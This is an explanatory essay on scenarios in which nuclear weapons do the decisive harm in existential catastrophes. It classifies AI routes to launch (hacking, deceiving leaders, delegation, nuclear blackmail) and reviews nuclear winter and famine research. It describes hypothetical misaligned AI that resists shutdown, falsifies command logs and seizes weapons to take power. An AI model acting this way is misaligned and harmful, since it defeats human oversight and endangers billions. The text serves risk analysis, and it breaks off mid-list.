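# Nuclear weapons as the final step in existential-risk scenarios

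## What it means for nuclear weapons to be the final step

Some accounts of how humanity could die out or permanently lose control of its future begin with an artificial intelligence, a pandemic or a contest between great powers, and end with a nuclear attack that does the harm from which people cannot recover. For example, a company builds an AI system whose goals differ from those its engineers meant to give it. Because people could switch it off before it achieves those goals, the system breaks into a military network and sends missile crews what look like valid launch orders. The country under attack fires back, and the survivors on both sides have too little government, industry and communication left to resist whatever the system does next.

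This kind of scenario works only if nuclear war can do damage on that scale, someone or something wants the war or blunders into it, a real or forged order reaches the weapons, and, in most cases, the first explosions lead to many more. Each of these conditions can fail separately. The version above also leaves out the obvious problem that the AI runs on electricity and the war would wreck the grid.

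### Catastrophes, arsenals and command

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Many people could survive the second kind. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith considers the key risk from AI to be that one AI system, or many, will permanently and collectively disempower nearly all humans.

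A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. An AI takeover happens when one or more AI systems gain power that humans cannot take back, whether or not anyone dies. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a philosophical paper on AI with abilities at or above the human level, treats a takeover as a catastrophe if it leads to human extinction, the loss of humanity's control over its future, or a disenfranchisement that leaves people unable to lead flourishing lives. Only extinction requires killing, a distinction that matters for later scenarios in which nuclear weapons are not launched.

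Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) gives an estimated total of 12,187 warheads in January 2026, including about 9,745 in military stockpiles for potential use. States had deployed about 4,012 warheads with missiles and aircraft, and 2,100 to 2,200 of these were on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American. The number on high alert matters more than the total for the scenarios here, because an intruder or a frightened leader can fire only weapons that are ready for launch.

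The main stated purpose of nuclear weapons is deterrence, in which a state threatens to answer an attack so destructively that no one attacks. The threat works only if enough of the state's weapons would survive a nuclear attack for it to retaliate. This ability, called second strike, rests largely on submarines and mobile launchers, which are hard to find. A state that doubts its weapons would survive may instead plan to launch under attack, firing on warning of an incoming strike before it lands.

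Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures by which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and transmits the order. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) includes satellites, early-warning radars, command centres, communication links, launch control centres, the crews of submarines, bombers and missile sites, the analysts who sift through warnings, and the work of preventing unauthorised use. These systems differ considerably between states. Britain has nuclear weapons only at sea, and its command system supports no conventional operations, whereas China has dual-use weapons on land and at sea. A claim that an AI could "hack nuclear command" is therefore always about a particular country's system, even if no country is named.

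### The definition

The final step of a scenario is the mechanism that does the decisive harm, meaning the harm that moves humanity from a position it could recover from to one it could not. Nuclear weapons are the final step when something other than the arsenals starts the scenario, but the explosions and the fires, fallout, famine and collapse that follow them cause that harm.

The final step in this sense need not come last in time, and it can be decisive without being indispensable. Suppose an AI has both a missile force and an engineered virus and uses the missiles. The missiles are the final step in that scenario, although the virus might have worked as well. No amount of detail about the missiles can show whether removing them would have saved anyone, because that depends on substitution of means, in which an attacker turns to another weapon or method when defenders close one off.

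*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) breaks a risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence, which helps keep cause and mechanism apart. In one of its examples, the hazard is an AI with superintelligent capabilities, the event is that the AI creates bioweapons and builds drones, and the consequence is human extinction. If the event were a nuclear missile launch instead, the hazard and the consequence would stay the same. The paper observes that discussion of such scenarios typically concentrates on the hazard, either on not building a superintelligent AI or on making sure its goals are good enough. The event gets much less attention, and nuclear weapons as a final step belong to that part of the scenario.

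The final-step role differs from two related ideas. The first is a risk factor, which makes another catastrophe more likely without itself doing the decisive harm. For example, a regional war could damage relations between governments and so weaken their response to a later pandemic. The second is nuclear war as a risk in its own right, which needs no outside cause, as when a radar fault convinces a state that missiles are on their way and it fires. The boundary is blurred because every nuclear war that starts on purpose has some political quarrel behind it. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Better radar would have prevented the war in the radar example, while an agreement about AI might also prevent a war that grew out of a race to build it.

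### Origin, spread and endgame

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) offers the fullest framework for sorting such stories. It divides any extinction into three phases and pairs each with a layer of defence. The origin is how the harm starts, and the defence is prevention. Scaling is how the harm reaches global size, which a response can stop. The endgame is how a global catastrophe reaches everyone or prevents recovery, and the defence is resilience, which includes isolated communities, stored food and the ability of a few survivors to rebuild.

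Each phase has its own classes, which ignore the physical type of the disaster. Origins include accidents, where a small group foresaw the harm as possible but did not intend it; unseen risks, where a small group had no idea; and conflicts, where large numbers of people do harm on purpose. Harm can scale by cascading through many small steps, as an epidemic does, or by leverage, in one or a few very large jumps. Leverage is commonest in systems that people designed to concentrate power, and nuclear war is one of the authors' examples, since a few individuals attached to a chain of command can start it. In the endgame, a habitat risk ruins the environment people live in, a capability risk removes something society needs for its long-term survival, and an agency risk involves a deliberate actor trying to reach everybody. Of the five scenarios that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify as examples,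 three bear on nuclear weapons or AI:

| Scenario | Origin | Scaling | Endgame |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false alarm triggers nuclear war, and a nuclear winter follows | Accident | Leverage | Habitat |
| A conventional proxy war escalates to nuclear war, and civilisation collapses irreversibly | Conflict | Leverage | Capability |
| Unforeseen rapid learning produces an AI agent that kills humans to pre-empt interference | Unseen | Leverage | Agency |

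(Nuclear winter is global cooling and crop failure caused by soot from burning cities.)

Nuclear weapons do not appear in the endgame column. In both war scenarios they act in the scaling phase, and the cold or the loss of an advanced society then kills the survivors. "Final step" as defined above is therefore a wider term than "endgame", since it covers both the exchange of warheads and the damage that follows. The AI scenario does not specify a weapon. It could be nuclear missiles, in which case the scenario would combine the leverage of a nuclear arsenal with an actor able to search for survivors, which a nuclear winter cannot do.

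The framework comes with a small piece of arithmetic. Let *c* be the probability that a risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, *g* the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* the probability that the global catastrophe then ends in extinction. The probability of extinction from that risk is

*p = c × g × e*.

With made-up values of one in ten, one in two and one in fifty, *p* is one in a thousand, and halving any one of the factors reduces it to one in two thousand. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that defenders should ask which factor they can halve the most times. They concede that they have not considered interactions between layers or between risks. This is a large omission for a hostile AI, which, unlike an asteroid, can respond to defences. If it found the missiles well guarded, it might put its effort into something else, and the overall risk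 would then fall by less than half. The framework also covers only extinction, not the other ways humanity could lose its future, so its table has no row for a bloodless AI takeover.

### Where the idea appears

In most writing on AI risk, nuclear weapons appear as one item in a list. Carlsmith's list, which others quote, has eleven factors that could affect whether a power-seeking AI succeeds, including hacking, money, computing power, human labour and social influence. The last is "destructive capacity". He writes that widespread destruction, coercion or even extinction would be one salient way to disempower humans, and that threats of these could help an AI achieve other goals. The possible mechanisms he names are biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; armed drones and robots; weapons not yet invented; surveillance and confinement of whole populations; and attacks on, or mere indifference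 to, the food, water, air, energy and climate that people need to live.

Carlsmith explains in a footnote that an AI would not need to hate people to do any of this, since destroying competitors can be useful for almost any goal they threaten. A second footnote adds that deterrence might not restrain it. Mutually assured destruction, the condition in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return, requires a known attacker with something to lose in a known place. An AI that had copied itself across many computers might lack the "return address" needed for retaliation.

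Carlsmith hedges all this heavily. He offers the mechanisms as illustrations, grants that humans would have some advantages (the world's infrastructure suits human use), and adds that an AI's main route to power could be peaceful, by selling goods and services that people want. He shows only that nuclear weapons are a conceivable means, and he does not describe how an AI would obtain a warhead. Later writers who cite the passage have sometimes had little other evidence.

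The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours gives a similar list of seven techniques and calls destructive capacity the most dangerous. It also states explicitly what Carlsmith only implies, that an AI could gain destructive power by hacking military systems and then use that power to gain influence. One reader replied that a takeover of this kind would end in an ordinary war between an AI and the rest of the planet. The reader argued that the AI would lose such a war today, because it needs electricity and nearly all military equipment still has manual components, but acknowledged that this might change.

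In *8 possible high-level goals for work on nuclear risk*, Michael Aird, posting as MichaelA (2022), distinguished the idea more clearly from related ones. He divided the paths from nuclear risk to long-term harm into fairly direct, foreseeable ones and indirect, vague ones. A nuclear winter that kills almost everyone is a direct path, while a war that changes relations between the great powers is an indirect one, even if it involves few detonations. Aird placed Carlsmith's scenario among the direct paths but kept it distinct from the rest because it does not depend on whether political and military leaders would choose to attack cities. *Nuclear arms reduction to lower AI risk*, a short online proposal from the same year, argued that states should cut their launch-ready arsenals partly because a powerful AI that turned against humans could manipulate or exploit them.

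### Four routes

Scenarios that end with nuclear weapons as the final step follow one of four routes. The routes differ in who decides to launch, and therefore in how much control over the weapons each scenario assumes and how much it depends on escalation. Escalation is the rise in the scale or kind of violence that takes a conflict to nuclear use, and from limited to general nuclear war.

An unauthorised launch is one that the person entitled to order it did not order. On this route, the AI gains control of the weapons, or of the means to send orders that crews will accept, and no head of government takes part. This requires a strong assumption about control, because the AI has to defeat locks, codes and human procedures designed to stop it. The scenario can assume little about escalation if the AI controls enough weapons. An AI able to fire a thousand warheads needs nobody to retaliate,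 while one able to fire only three needs the victim to strike back, preferably at a state that did nothing. Maas and colleagues call this pattern catalytic escalation, in which a third party's malicious interference with one state's command system causes a nuclear war between two states.

In a deception scenario, an AI, or a human using one, corrupts sensor readings, intelligence reports or public information until a leader who can order a nuclear strike believes that an attack has begun or is about to begin. This requires little control over the weapons, only access to what leaders see and hear, and enough time before somebody notices the fraud. The scenario then depends almost entirely on escalation. The leader has to respond to the false report with nuclear weapons instead of waiting, and the other side has to respond to that real strike with a large one. A policy of launching under attack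 makes the leader's response more plausible.

Delegation means giving a machine part or all of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The state grants this control, so nobody has to break into the system. The precedent is the Soviet system known as Perimeter or "Dead Hand". As Maas and colleagues describe it, the system kept a small number of human operators but, once switched on in a crisis, could launch the Soviet arsenal more or less automatically if its sensors showed signs of a nuclear attack and it had lost contact with the Kremlin. They found few states interested in full automation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, acknowledge recent assurances from several governments but doubt that every nuclear power would keep to them, since automation may appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The scenario assumes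 that a state chooses to give up some control, a choice most governments disavow. It also assumes that the machine would fire when a human would have held back, because of a false reading, a flaw in its training or goals of its own. Delegation can also stop short of the launch decision, as when an AI draws up the target list after a human gives the order.

The remaining route is war between states, set off by another crisis. Humans control the weapons throughout, and no AI needs to have goals. A pandemic, a famine or a race to build superintelligent AI leads nuclear-armed states to fight, and they escalate in the ordinary way. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race is especially likely to cause such a war. Nobody can count AI capabilities as they count aircraft or missiles, so two states may each go to war expecting to win, or one may attack for fear of falling behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum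 (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that AI might locate an opponent's missiles and submarines and so make a disarming strike look feasible. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent search. Rendall and colleagues reply that a state could still be quick to fire if it mistakenly feared losing its ability to retaliate.

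The more a scenario assumes about an AI's ability to seize weapons, the less it has to assume about how governments behave, and vice versa. Someone who doubts that an AI could seize weapons by hacking therefore has a good objection to the unauthorised launch scenario but almost none to the interstate war scenario. The opposite is true of someone who trusts leaders to hold back in a crisis.

Maas and colleagues describe six scenarios in which AI raises nuclear risk, and these fit the routes fairly well. Automated decision-making corresponds to delegation. AI-assisted cyberattacks on command systems can lead to an unauthorised launch, and a polluted information environment can lead to deception. The other three (shorter decision times, AI in systems peripheral to nuclear command, such as power grids, and AI that unsettles the strategic balance) mostly raise the risk of war between states. But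 their chapter concerns military AI of the present and near future, and none of its scenarios requires an AI with its own goals. Their threshold for a global catastrophe, a million deaths across several regions within a few years, is also far lower than the existential one.

Routes can overlap. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI-enabled nuclear command system that only pretends to share its operators' aims. It shows them logs of secure authentications and confirmations from an ally's command system, while its internal processes tend towards launch. The paper calls the result "de facto delegation", but it could equally be classed as deception or unauthorised launch. The scenario is best classified by the last decision before the missiles launch. It is deception if officers send the order because the logs fooled them,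 and unauthorised launch if the system sends it without permission. Delegation then means authority that a state knowingly handed over.

### Hard cases

An AI that gains control of a nuclear arsenal might never fire it. It could threaten to, and demand computing power, factories, legal immunity or the surrender of other weapons. Carlsmith and 80,000 Hours both regard such threats as a way of gaining power. If governments give in and their concessions make the AI impossible to remove, the result is an existential catastrophe with no explosion and perhaps no deaths. Nuclear weapons are still the final step here, because the AI gains its power through a threat that depends on the arsenal. This stretches the definition from use to coercion, and makes estimates of casualties and cooling relevant only to how frightening the threat would be. The AI's power may not be permanent, however, because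 blackmail works only while the AI controls the weapons, and crews can cut cables or take warheads off missiles. If the AI uses the time it gains to secure power in some other way, and governments could have removed it until then, that other source of power is the final step and the nuclear threat is an earlier one.

The order of events can also be reversed, with nuclear war coming first. Suppose two states fight a limited nuclear war, the frightened great powers that survive rush to build military AI with little regard for safety, and a misaligned system takes over. Aird lists riskier development of AI or biological weapons after a nuclear conflict among the indirect paths. The war makes the catastrophe more likely and may even be necessary for it. Nuclear weapons are still a risk factor in this scenario and AI is the final step, because humanity could have recovered from the war but not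 from the takeover.

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, wrote that pandemics and nuclear war concern him more than AI doom, and that AI could not easily cause human extinction. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replied that he was looking at the wrong moment, because an AI already in control could easily kill a population even with primitive means, as historical genocides show, and would have billions of years to do it. If that is right, suppose an AI takes power and fires nuclear missiles at the remaining humans a century later. The missiles would kill them but would not be the final step, because humanity would have permanently lost its prospects when the AI took power. In AI takeover scenarios, nuclear weapons are therefore decisive only as a way of winning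 control, which is a narrower role than the word "extinction" suggests.

The last case begins with a pandemic that kills most people and leaves scattered groups who could eventually rebuild. A nuclear war then kills them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that two global catastrophes in quick succession might cause extinction even if neither would have done so alone. They compare this on a small scale to the deadliest accident in aviation history, a collision between two aircraft on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic there, and the congestion prevented the usual use of separate routes for taxiing and take-off. The war is the final step by the definition, because recovery was possible until it happened. If the pandemic also caused the war, say by provoking a fight over vaccines or food, it is the initial cause and the case belongs to the fourth route.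 If the war would have happened anyway, the pandemic is a risk factor because it made humanity less resilient.

In the table's proxy war scenario, by contrast, the final step comes after the nuclear exchange. Civilisation collapses and never recovers, and a later disaster that an advanced society would easily have avoided kills the remaining people. The nuclear war had already done the decisive harm, provided that the collapse was permanent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the likelihood of such a permanent loss an open and important question.

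## Whether a nuclear war could end humanity or its prospects

A nuclear war could be an existential catastrophe in three ways. It could kill everyone, wreck industrial civilisation so badly that the survivors never rebuild it, or leave a working civilisation with permanently worse prospects, for example under a tyranny that nobody can remove. Nearly all the research is about how many people would die, which is directly relevant to extinction but only loosely relevant to the other two outcomes.

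The astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that most people accepted that a full nuclear war might end civilisation, at least in the Northern Hemisphere. Some policymakers, he wrote, dismissed talk of human extinction as alarmist or irrelevant, and this division of opinion persists today.

### Blast, fire and fallout

When a warhead explodes in the air, its heat burns people and starts fires kilometres away. A shock wave then knocks down buildings and starts more fires. It can also blow out some of the first flames, leaving rubble that smoulders and may flare up later, according to the US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress ordered.

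The area that one warhead wrecks is easy to estimate. Take an explosion of 100 kilotons, equal to 100,000 tonnes of TNT, which is a fairly typical size for a modern long-range weapon. At the most damaging height, it raises the air pressure by five pounds per square inch or more, enough to bring down most houses, out to about 3.3 kilometres. The area of severe damage is

π × 3.3² ≈ 34 square kilometres.

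If all of the world's roughly 12,187 warheads were this size, every one worked, and no two areas of destruction overlapped, they would cover about 414,000 square kilometres, slightly less than California. That is 0.28 per cent of the Earth's roughly 149 million square kilometres of land. If fire doubled the radius of destruction, the share would rise to 1.1 per cent. Making every warhead ten times as powerful would multiply the area by less than five, because the radius grows only with the cube root of the explosive power.

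The explosions alone would leave most of humanity alive, even in the largest war scenario discussed below. In that scenario, 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons would severely damage about 0.1 per cent of the world's land. Because people are concentrated in small areas, the explosions would kill a larger share of the population, around 5 per cent in the model, or 360 million people.

Fallout reaches further. An explosion near the ground draws up debris and makes it radioactive. Much of it falls downwind within a day, while finer particles travel around the world and settle more slowly. By a common rule of thumb, the radiation's intensity falls tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, so after two days it is about a hundredth of what it was after one hour, and after two weeks about a thousandth. People who can stay under cover for a few weeks avoid most of the dose.

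Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist who has worked on nuclear winter since the 1980s, estimates that explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as fallout. His estimate appears in CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the outline of a Stanford University lecture. The National Academies review can't be used to check it because fallout was outside the review's scope.

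### Soot, cooling and famine

Toon thinks that environmental change and social breakdown could kill ten times as many people again, a number approaching the population of the planet. The argument starts with burning cities. If there is enough fuel and the weather allows, separate fires merge into a firestorm, a single large fire with a powerful column of rising air that carries black soot upwards. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can remain for years. Sunlight heats the dark particles, which lifts them higher, and winds spread them around the world. Less sunlight then reaches the ground, so the land cools, rainfall declines and harvests fail, even in countries that took no part in the war.

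The nuclear winter hypothesis dates from 1983, when Toon, Sagan and three colleagues modelled wars between the United States and the Soviet Union. Interest faded after the Cold War and returned in the 2000s, when the arsenals of India and Pakistan were growing (Johns Hopkins APL, 2024).

The main estimate of the resulting famine is by Xia and colleagues (2022). The review *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* describes their work as a comprehensive model of the food system. They ran a climate model for six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 million tonnes. They fed the resulting sunlight, temperature and rainfall into a model of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, and the changes at sea into a model of fisheries. They assumed that stored food runs out in the first year and that all international food trade stops. For the figures below, they also assumed that people eat half of the grain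 now fed to livestock, and that each country gives 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many people as it can and nothing to the rest.

| War | Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan | 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan | 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
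| United States and its allies, Russia and China | 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the smallest case, farmland cools by at most 1.5°C on average and crops yield 7 per cent fewer calories. In the largest, farmland cools by almost 15°C and crops yield about 90 per cent fewer calories. For comparison, the world as a whole was about 5°C colder in the last ice age than it is now.

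Even the largest case falls far short of extinction. Of the 6.7 billion people in the model, which uses the 2010 population, about 1.4 billion would still have food after two years. That number falls to about a billion if everyone killed by the explosions would otherwise have been among them. Australia does best, because wheat supplies almost half of its calories once trade stops and Australian wheat tolerates the cooler climate well. New Zealand also suffers less than most countries. Xia and colleagues expect both to attract refugees.

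What people do after the war matters nearly as much as the soot. Xia and colleagues calculate that if people ate all the grain now fed to animals, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* cites other models in which continued trade and fast, large-scale adaptation prevent many or potentially all of the famine deaths. But the review also points out that industry in the bombed countries would collapse, leaving farmers elsewhere short of fertiliser and pesticide. Xia and colleagues did not account for these shortages or for shortages of fuel. Equal sharing also looks optimistic just after several large countries have lost their capitals.

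Newer work on crops broadly supports the size of the losses. A Penn State team modelled maize in *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* and found that world production falls by 7 per cent after a regional war and 80 per cent after a global one, according to PreventionWeb's *Simulating the unthinkable*. The soot in these two cases matches the smallest and largest amounts in the table. Blouin, Abrams and colleagues (2026), in *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter*, grew staple crops in chambers that reproduced the dim light and cold. Wheat, canola and potatoes gave usable harvests under tropical conditions, but under temperate conditions the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight. Existing crop models do not include this failure, so they may overestimate wheat yields further from the equator.

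Soot also damages the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* (Le Page, 2026) reports modelling by Zhihong Zhuo and her colleagues, who compared a war in South Asia producing 5 million tonnes of soot with an American-Russian war producing 16 million. The smaller war damaged the ozone layer more because tropical air currents carry pollutants higher and keep them up for longer. Ultraviolet levels rose by up to 30 per cent even in the tropics.

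Increased ultraviolet radiation after a nuclear war could reduce harvests after temperatures recover, but its direct effect on human health is small by comparison. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of extra skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia, and more than five times as many when the following century is included.

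In Zhuo's scenario, an American-Russian war produces about a tenth as much soot as the one in the table. Much of the disagreement about nuclear winter comes from scenario choices like this, which researchers make before they run a climate model.

### How much soot would rise

The two best-known research groups disagree about whether the soot would reach the stratosphere. One, which includes Alan Robock, is based at Rutgers University, the University of Colorado and the National Center for Atmospheric Research. The other, led by Jon Reisner, is at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) attributes their opposite conclusions to differences in how they treat the source of the soot and what kind of fire they expect in a bombed city.

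Robock's side estimates how much soot the cities would produce and places it high in the model atmosphere. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) simulated the fire and its smoke first, then passed the result to a climate model. They found that a war with a hundred 15-kiloton weapons would produce about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the 5 million that Robock's side assumes. But most of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain could remove it. The cooling was slight, brief and concentrated around the Arctic, and they concluded that there would be no nuclear winter.

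Robock and colleagues objected that the simulated city contained too little fuel, that the wind was too strong for a firestorm, that the simulation stopped too early, and that it ignored the heat released when water vapour in the smoke condenses into cloud. That heat can push a plume much higher. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos group ran more simulations over a range of fuel loads and regarded the fuel objection as answered. They said their wind, at 2.4 metres per second, was gentle enough for a firestorm to form. They conceded that more work was needed on the heat from clouds. This concession is significant, although clouds could also reduce the soot by raining it out, a process the National Academies list as a major unknown.

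Both sides cite forest fires. Xia and colleagues note that smoke from recent fires in Canada and Australia rose into the stratosphere after sunlight heated it, as their models predict soot from burning cities would. Reisner and colleagues note that large forest fires have had little lasting effect on climate. These observations are compatible because the fires put at most 20,000 tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest case in the table. The fires confirm that sunlight can make smoke rise that high, but they were too small to show how much soot a burning city would send up.

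The National Academies committee did no modelling and did not choose between the groups. It proposed four war scenarios for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead. It also advised modellers to assume a realistic mixture of urban and non-urban targets, and judged that states would more likely use about half of their arsenals than all of them. The largest scenario in the table is extreme by these standards, since its 4,400 warheads exceed the number that all states now have deployed with missiles and aircraft. The committee thought the fires and their smoke were the largest source of physical uncertainty, and found that the response of societies and economies was also very uncertain. Each step in the chain depends on the one before, so the uncertainty accumulates in the estimated number of dead.

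In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, a commentary on the review, Ross (2025) observes that researchers largely agree about what would follow if a lot of soot rose high enough, but disagree about whether that would happen. He adds that university and civilian scientists generally expect severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories doubt it. The laboratories have a lot at stake, because if severe cooling is likely, even an unanswered nuclear attack would ruin the attacker's own harvests, which undermines the case for weapons designed to strike first.

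Ross fairly complains that the laboratories do not collaborate with their civilian counterparts. A scientist's employer is a reason to check the work, but it doesn't show whether the work is right about how high smoke rises. Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Accessible Climate and Impact Model Output*, have made checking easier by opening the output of the nuclear winter models to other researchers. A United Nations scientific panel is also reassessing the effects of nuclear war (Pugwash, *The Effects of a Nuclear War*, 2026). Its report, which Ross expects in 2027, will be the first UN study of the environmental effects since 1988.

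If an AI controlled the launch, part of this uncertainty would disappear, because the committee's doubts about targets and numbers of warheads concern wars that governments fight for military reasons. A hostile AI trying to do the most harm could aim every warhead at the cities with the most fuel, which would push the outcome towards the top of the table. The physics of the fires would still be uncertain. Extra warheads would also have less and less effect, because there are only so many large cities and because the National Academies think the loss of sunlight may level off once the smoke is thick enough.

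### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

The most direct test of the extinction claim is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published at RAND in May 2025. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that his team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", and tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count a collapse of society as extinction. The technologies they considered were nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate.

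The report considers three ways AI might bring about the use of nuclear weapons, which correspond to the delegation, deception and unauthorised launch routes. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes them at length. The deception could consist of persuasive messages about an adversary or falsified technical data and signals. An AI that took control without authority would most likely do so through computer networks.

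The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction by any of them, mainly because the weapons are limited. Vermeer argues that even an AI able to launch every warhead would most likely fail to cause extinction. People are too numerous and widely scattered to target directly, and the warheads could not irradiate all usable farmland. Even if the AI targeted the places with the most fuel, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

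Toon uses the same asteroid as a warning, since it caused a physically similar but more extreme darkening and killed about 75 per cent of known species. On extinction, the comparison supports Vermeer more than Toon, because humans can store food, build shelters and choose what to plant, and the war would be milder than the asteroid impact. The comparison is much less reassuring about how many people would survive.

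The team judged the other two technologies more dangerous. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but the team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, and could not rule out extinction if something then hunted down isolated communities. Climate heating was the clearest threat. A few hundred million tonnes of certain industrial gases, which trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The report calls this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although the team was unsure how an AI would bring it about.

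The RAND team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of these methods:

- the objective of causing it
- control over the physical systems involved, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help and do not notice in time
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintain it are gone

Nuclear weapons make the last of these especially hard, because the war would wreck the electricity grid.

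Existential Risk Observatory complains that RAND gives no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three technologies. This is a fair criticism of the overall hypothesis but does not affect the finding on nuclear weapons. More relevant here, the Observatory reads the RAND report as treating deception and unauthorised control as serious risks, and as denying that they are existential only because a single nuclear winter is unlikely to kill everyone. On that reading, the report's conclusion depends on how much harm nuclear weapons can do. It would offer less reassurance to someone worried about outcomes short of extinction, including a takeover, which would require far fewer deaths.

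### Collapse, a second catastrophe and a damaged world

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, but whether they could revive an industrial civilisation is a separate question. In NTI's October 2026 paper *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, the political scientist Nick Ritchie argues that societies now depend on tightly linked systems for food, water, energy, trade and finance, whose operators sacrificed resilience for efficiency. Even a limited nuclear exchange could make these systems fail one after another, far from any explosion, and overwhelm governments when people most need them.

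This is a good argument that collapse could spread, but a collapse is existential only if it is permanent. Survivors would inherit books, tools, scrap metal and the knowledge that electricity and vaccines are possible, none of which the first farmers had. In the worst case that Xia and colleagues modelled, about a billion people would survive, some in countries that no warhead had hit. But earlier generations have already used up the most accessible coal, oil and ores, and few people know how to make a modern machine from raw materials. Australia might grow enough wheat but run short of the imported fuel it needs to harvest and move it. No global industrial society has ever collapsed, so there is no record of how often one recovers. Recovery seems more likely the more industry and government survive in at least one region.

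Like Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, the RAND team worry about two catastrophes in succession, because the survivors of the first "will be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe".

An attacker could deliberately combine a pathogen with nuclear weapons. The RAND team note that a pathogen would not have to be more than 99 per cent lethal if an AI also fired nuclear weapons at the remaining population centres. As a rough illustration, if 800,000 people survived and gathered in groups of 500, there would be 1,600 groups, fewer than the number of warheads now on high alert. The amount of land to be covered, which limits nuclear weapons against a population of eight billion, would hardly matter. The attacker would still have to find the groups, keep the missiles working through a pandemic that had killed most of their crews, and strike again as people moved. This requires an attacker that can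 still act after the pandemic and still intends to kill the survivors.

Lasting political damage is the hardest outcome to study and the one that could result from the fewest deaths. The National Academies list mass displacement, psychological trauma and the possible loss of civil liberties among the social effects of a nuclear conflict. Governments that take emergency powers to ration food might keep them. Surviving powers might also trust one another too little to cooperate on later dangers. To count as existential, such damage would have to last indefinitely, but most of it would probably fade over decades or centuries, as it has after past wars. Nobody has shown how a nuclear war would make it permanent, although the argument that it could would be considerably stronger if technology let a small group hold power forever.

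### Published estimates

*Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the chance of extinction below 1 per cent even if the major powers used their entire arsenals. The world had about 14,000 warheads at the time. The figure is one writer's judgement after investigating the possible mechanisms, and it assumes that such a war happens. In the comments, the writer agreed that it covered only present risks. States had more than 70,000 warheads during the Cold War and could build that many again, or combine them with other weapons of mass destruction.

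*A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter* estimates the cooling by blending results from both sides of the soot dispute and allowing for attacks on military targets in place of cities. In this model, 20 per cent of large nuclear wars cool the land by at least 1°C and only 1 per cent cool it by at least 4°C. Most large wars would then affect the climate less than the smallest case in the table. The blending is a weakness if the groups disagree about whether bombed cities produce firestorms that carry soot into the stratosphere. One of them may be right, and the average then describes a moderate outcome that neither expects. If Robock's side is right, the chance of severe cooling is much higher than 1 per cent.

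## Whether a misaligned AI would have reason to use nuclear weapons

A misaligned AI could take power without killing everyone, so a weapon that leaves a billion survivors might still be useful to it. The argument that it would use nuclear weapons has four premises:

1. The AI has goals that people would obstruct if they could.
2. Force, or the threat of force, would serve those goals better than patience or a deal.
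3. Nuclear weapons would overcome human opposition better than the other means within the AI's reach.
4. Afterwards, the AI would still have enough electricity, hardware and labour to pursue its goals.

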